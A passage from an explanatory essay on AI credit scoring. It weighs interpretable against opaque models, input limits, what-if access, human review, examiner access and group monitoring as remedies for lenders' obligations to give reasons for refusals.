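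Whether this reduces accuracy depends on which readable model a lender uses. Logistic regression, the simplest, is less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an AUC of 71.9 percent for it on Taiwanese credit card data, compared with 77.5 percent for XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program. Baesens and colleagues found that TabPFN-3, a recent foundation model for tables of data, beat logistic regression on all 14 default datasets they tried.

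More flexible readable models come much closer. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves by boosting. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's, and in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) it ranked above XGBoost on average. But that ranking used tasks that involve predicting quantities, whereas a lender usually predicts a yes-or-no outcome. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into categories, so a lender has to try several methods on its own data.

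A bank with a few dozen conventional inputs probably loses little accuracy by choosing a readable model. A lender like Revolut, whose model works from raw events, is likely to lose more. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, and embeddings exist largely to capture such combinations.

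Models described as readable can also be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) points out that EBMs often learn such jagged patterns for pairs of inputs that an expert cannot check them against common sense. Koike's model, which restricts each pair to a simple smooth shape, was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets and nearly as accurate as those that use pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable design, warns that the model's rules can still reflect bias in the data.

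The example lender's model is as readable as a model can be, but its refusals still have no principal reasons. A readable model lets a lender state the reasons correctly. The list of reasons will be short only if the model uses few inputs or a few inputs matter much more than the rest.

### Limits on what lenders may score

If the law bars lenders from scoring an applicant's email provider, they don't have to explain why it mattered. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive already limits lenders to relevant financial and economic information. As Górski notes, that information must also be necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the loan, so lenders should collect less of it for a small purchase on invoice than for a large loan.

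The AI Act also bans some forms of social scoring, in which a system rates people over time on their social behavior or personality and the rating leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context. Górski distinguishes this from credit scoring that analyzes financial flows. A lender that scores applicants on their late-night browsing would find it harder to make that distinction.

Input limits are fairly easy to enforce, because an examiner needs only a list of what the model uses. They can also reduce a model's accuracy and the number of people it can score. Without the digital footprint, the furniture shop would have lost about five points of AUC and had no score for customers unknown to the bureau.

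They also do little to limit complexity. Bank transactions are clearly evidence of income and expenses, so a rule like the directive's would probably allow a lender to score an embedding of them, even though embeddings are the hardest kind of input to describe. Permitted inputs can also be proxies for protected traits.

### Correcting the record and asking a person

Applicants usually know only the data they typed in. The rest may come from databases and may even be about someone else with the same name. A right to see the data, such as the one Colorado will introduce in January, lets applicants find these errors but doesn't show which of them affected the decision.

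Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose what-if access, which lets an applicant enter corrected values and see the new result. At the example lender, an applicant who found three false signals among the 18 would see that the refusal stands, but one who found four would see it reversed. This remedy works even when the signals are diffuse, because nobody has to decide which ones were the principal reasons.

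The main drawback of what-if access for the lender is that it could expose the model. If each query returned a score, 41 queries would be enough to work out every weight in the example lender's model. To make this harder, the lender could return only the decision or limit the number of queries, which would matter little to someone testing a few corrections. What-if access cannot help an applicant whose data are correct but whose score comes from a bad rule.

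A human reviewer can consider evidence that the model doesn't take as input, such as a signed contract for a new job. The applicant must then persuade the reviewer that the evidence changes the risk, since the lender has no model that can calculate its effect. A reviewer who lacks the time, information or authority to disagree with the software adds nothing. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on opaque risk assessments because the "computer said so".

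People with real discretion can misuse it, as Citibank's employees did, so a lender should record which refusals its reviewers reverse, and for whom. Review also takes staff time and helps only people who ask for it, so it won't help those who accept a plausible but wrong reason.

### Access for examiners, and results by group

An examiner with access to the model can re-run a refused application with one fact changed, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the surname, or recalculate the reasons using different reference records. The EU's AI Act allows market surveillance authorities to obtain source code, but these tests also require the trained model and the applicant's data as they were on the day of the decision, so lenders would have to keep both.

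Bordt and colleagues are right that an examiner with this access doesn't need a lender's explanations to find discrimination. But United States law requires lenders to give reasons, so someone has to check them. Even with full access, an examiner can't find a uniquely correct explanation of a complex model, but can identify many incorrect ones, such as those that cite a factor the model never used or one that helped the applicant.

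This is the most powerful of the remedies and probably the hardest for a public authority to staff. An examiner can re-run only a sample of decisions, and a refused applicant may never learn the result.

Without looking inside the model, a lender or regulator can monitor each group's approval rate and compare its predicted defaults with its actual ones. If the model overestimates the risk of some members of a group but the lender approves enough of them anyway, the lender will see that they default less often than predicted. Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so mistaken refusals are the hardest errors to detect. Monitoring also requires data or estimates of who belongs to each group, and it cannot show whether a particular refusal was wrong.

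### Unequal access to clear reasons

Monitoring can cover explanations as well as decisions. Kanziga and colleagues studied a hybrid model that combines a readable scorecard with a gradient-boosting correction. For each person, they calculated how much of the prediction came from the scorecard:

scorecard's share = scorecard's probability / (scorecard's probability + size of the correction)

When this share was below 70 percent, they classified the prediction as driven mainly by machine learning. The scorecard's weights don't adequately explain such a prediction, so a lender would need a post-hoc method such as SHAP to explain the rest.

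The researchers trained the model on surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and tested it on a fifth of them. The table shows how often each group's predictions fell into the category that is harder to explain:

| Groups compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Urban and rural | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| Secondary education or more, and primary or less | 35.9% | 68.3% |
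| Kenya and Uganda | 48.4% | 70.2% |
| Men and women | 59.5% | 59.4% |

A lender with such a system could give its clearest reasons to educated people in cities and its weakest to people who already have the least access to banks. An audit of approval rates alone would not detect this.

The result is limited because the model predicted whether people had a bank account, not whether they would repay a loan. The measure also gives the scorecard a larger share when its probability is higher, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge. With a correction of 5 points, the scorecard's share is 92 percent if it gives a probability of 60 percent, but only 67 percent if it gives 10 percent. Groups in which few people have accounts tend to get low probabilities, so part of the gap between groups may come from the formula.

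The pattern also did not hold for every marginalized group. Kanziga and colleagues defined a thin-file group by low education, no phone and no formal job, as a stand-in for people with little credit history. The scorecard's average share was slightly higher for this group (71.8 percent) than for the whole test sample (70.3 percent). The study shows that a hybrid system can give some people clearer explanations than others, but it does not show that people without credit histories generally get worse ones.

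### The case for wider access to credit

Many lenders would object that these remedies, though meant to protect people who are refused loans, would make loans scarcer. A conventional scorecard has almost no data on someone without a credit history. If behavioral data can identify the reliable borrowers among such people, a strict duty to explain might stop lenders from using it, and those borrowers might get clearer reasons for a refusal when they could have had a loan.

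There is decent evidence, including the furniture shop and South American phone studies, that behavioral data carry information about people with little or no credit history. Kanziga and colleagues found that the machine-learning correction raised the AUC by 5.8 points for the thin-file group, compared with 1.5 points overall. But that group contained only about 37 people with bank accounts, so the estimate is very uncertain. The correction also mostly reused ordinary survey answers such as age and country.

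Some evidence also suggests that the loans help. Kanziga and colleagues cite research on M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile lending service. About a third of eligible people took a loan, and the loans made borrowers roughly six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. This supports small digital loans, but it does not show that the lender needed a model too complicated to explain.

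Other evidence is less favorable, such as Goldman Sachs's abandoned experiment with Apple purchase records and Fuster and colleagues' findings on Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers. But none of the evidence, favorable or not, measures how a duty to explain affects lending, which is the effect the objection depends on. American lenders have had such a duty for half a century, and Affirm still adopted a transformer and approved people without FICO scores. That is weak evidence about stricter duties, since regulators have rarely checked whether the reasons lenders give match their models.

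A lender could get much of the benefit of an opaque model by using it only to approve people whom a readable model had rejected. Every refused applicant would then have failed the readable model, and the reasons drawn from it would be true and useful, because passing it would have been enough to get the loan. Those reasons would be incomplete, since the applicant had also failed the opaque model, and Regulation B would probably require reasons from both stages, as it does when an employee reviews borderline scores. The lender would also have to monitor which groups the opaque model helped, and it would give up the savings from refusing people whom only that model rates as risky.
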